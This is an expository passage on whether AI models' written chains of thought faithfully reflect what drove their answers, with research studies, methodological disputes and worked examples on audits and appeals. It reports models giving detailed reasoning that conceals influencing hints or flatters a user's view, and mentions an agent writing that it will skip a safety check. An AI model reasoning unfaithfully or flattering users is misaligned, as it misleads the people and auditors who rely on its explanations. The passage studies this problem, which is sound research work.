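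Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because the model uses it as input when writing the answer, but it may leave out other factors that influenced the answer.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, as Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They put the correct option in the same position in every example in a prompt. The models often chose the option in that position for the next question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning justified the wrong answers in detail but never mentioned the position.

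In newer tests, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Each model acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed its answers. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint tested for flattery, the models acknowledged it only 54% of the time. A user who asks a leading question may therefore get a detailed argument for their own opinion, with no sign that the opinion influenced it.

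In a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who read only the final answer would usually miss them.

These percentages depend on the method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge a warning that such tests can overstate the problem. Faithfulness also depends on the task. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but a model may keep writing out steps long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes models trained to reason as more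 faithful than other models but far from perfect.

Researchers often overlook these doubts. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% depend on the written reasoning accurately describing what the model does. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%.

This is good evidence for the learned-systems view, at least for large models. A language model's explanation is another output that someone has to check, unlike the two abnormal signs that trigger an alert under the written sepsis rule.

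A reader can check a chain of thought as an argument, even if it is a poor account of what happened inside the model. If a model calculates the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres, it may write that the long side is 13 centimetres and the perimeter is 30 centimetres. Anyone who knows Pythagoras' theorem can confirm this without knowing how the model got there. But checking a model's argument does not show whether a bank's model refused a loan because of the applicant's race, since the stated reasons could all be sound and still leave out the one that decided the case.

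### Developers, auditors and appeals

Explanations can help people find a model's weaknesses, as well as decide whether to accept an answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the numbers in their model that it put too high a price on extra bathrooms, so they found apartments it would misprice by looking for ones with too many bathrooms. The participants had the same numbers, but they were pricing one apartment at a time, while the researchers were looking for weaknesses and had time to do so.

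Developers of language models cannot find weaknesses this way, but they can run experiments. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do when the prompt changes. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two values "max" and "min", but "max" was not the largest number the code could return. After an automated investigator changed the names to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 attempts. The explanation that the names misled Gemma came from this experiment, not from Gemma itself, and it gives developers something to fix. Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars.

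Tools for inspecting a model's internals did less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI auditor three of them, and none improved its predictions of which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Similar tools had helped auditors in earlier studies, but in those studies researchers had trained the model to have a hidden quirk. The tools may be less helpful for finding faults that arise naturally.

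Written reasoning can help auditors even when it is incomplete. They learn something important when an agent writes that it will skip a safety check, but much less when its reasoning contains nothing suspicious. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chains of thought for monitoring and communication, but testing whether they are faithful before relying on them as explanations.

People affected by a decision may need to know the reasons for it in order to appeal. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI include auditing and redress, and the EU's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made by algorithms. An applicant who learns that a bank refused a loan because of an unpaid debt can show that they paid it, whether or not the explanation helped the loan officer. This works only if the explanation gives the actual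 reason for the refusal. Otherwise, the applicant may correct one record while a different one continues to count against them.

Explanations can also help at the moment of decision if they take much less time to check than the answer itself. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a long lease allows pets, and a wrong answer would cause ten hours of trouble. Reading the whole lease takes an hour and would catch nine out of ten mistakes, so by the earlier rule for when to check, it is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 60/(0.9 × 600), or about 11%. If the chatbot cites a clause, reading that clause takes two minutes. This might catch only six out of ten mistakes, because another clause could contain an exception, but it is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 2/(0.6 × 600), or about 0.6%. If the chatbot answers that the lease does not mention pets, it has no clause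 to cite, and the tenant has to read or search the whole lease to be sure.
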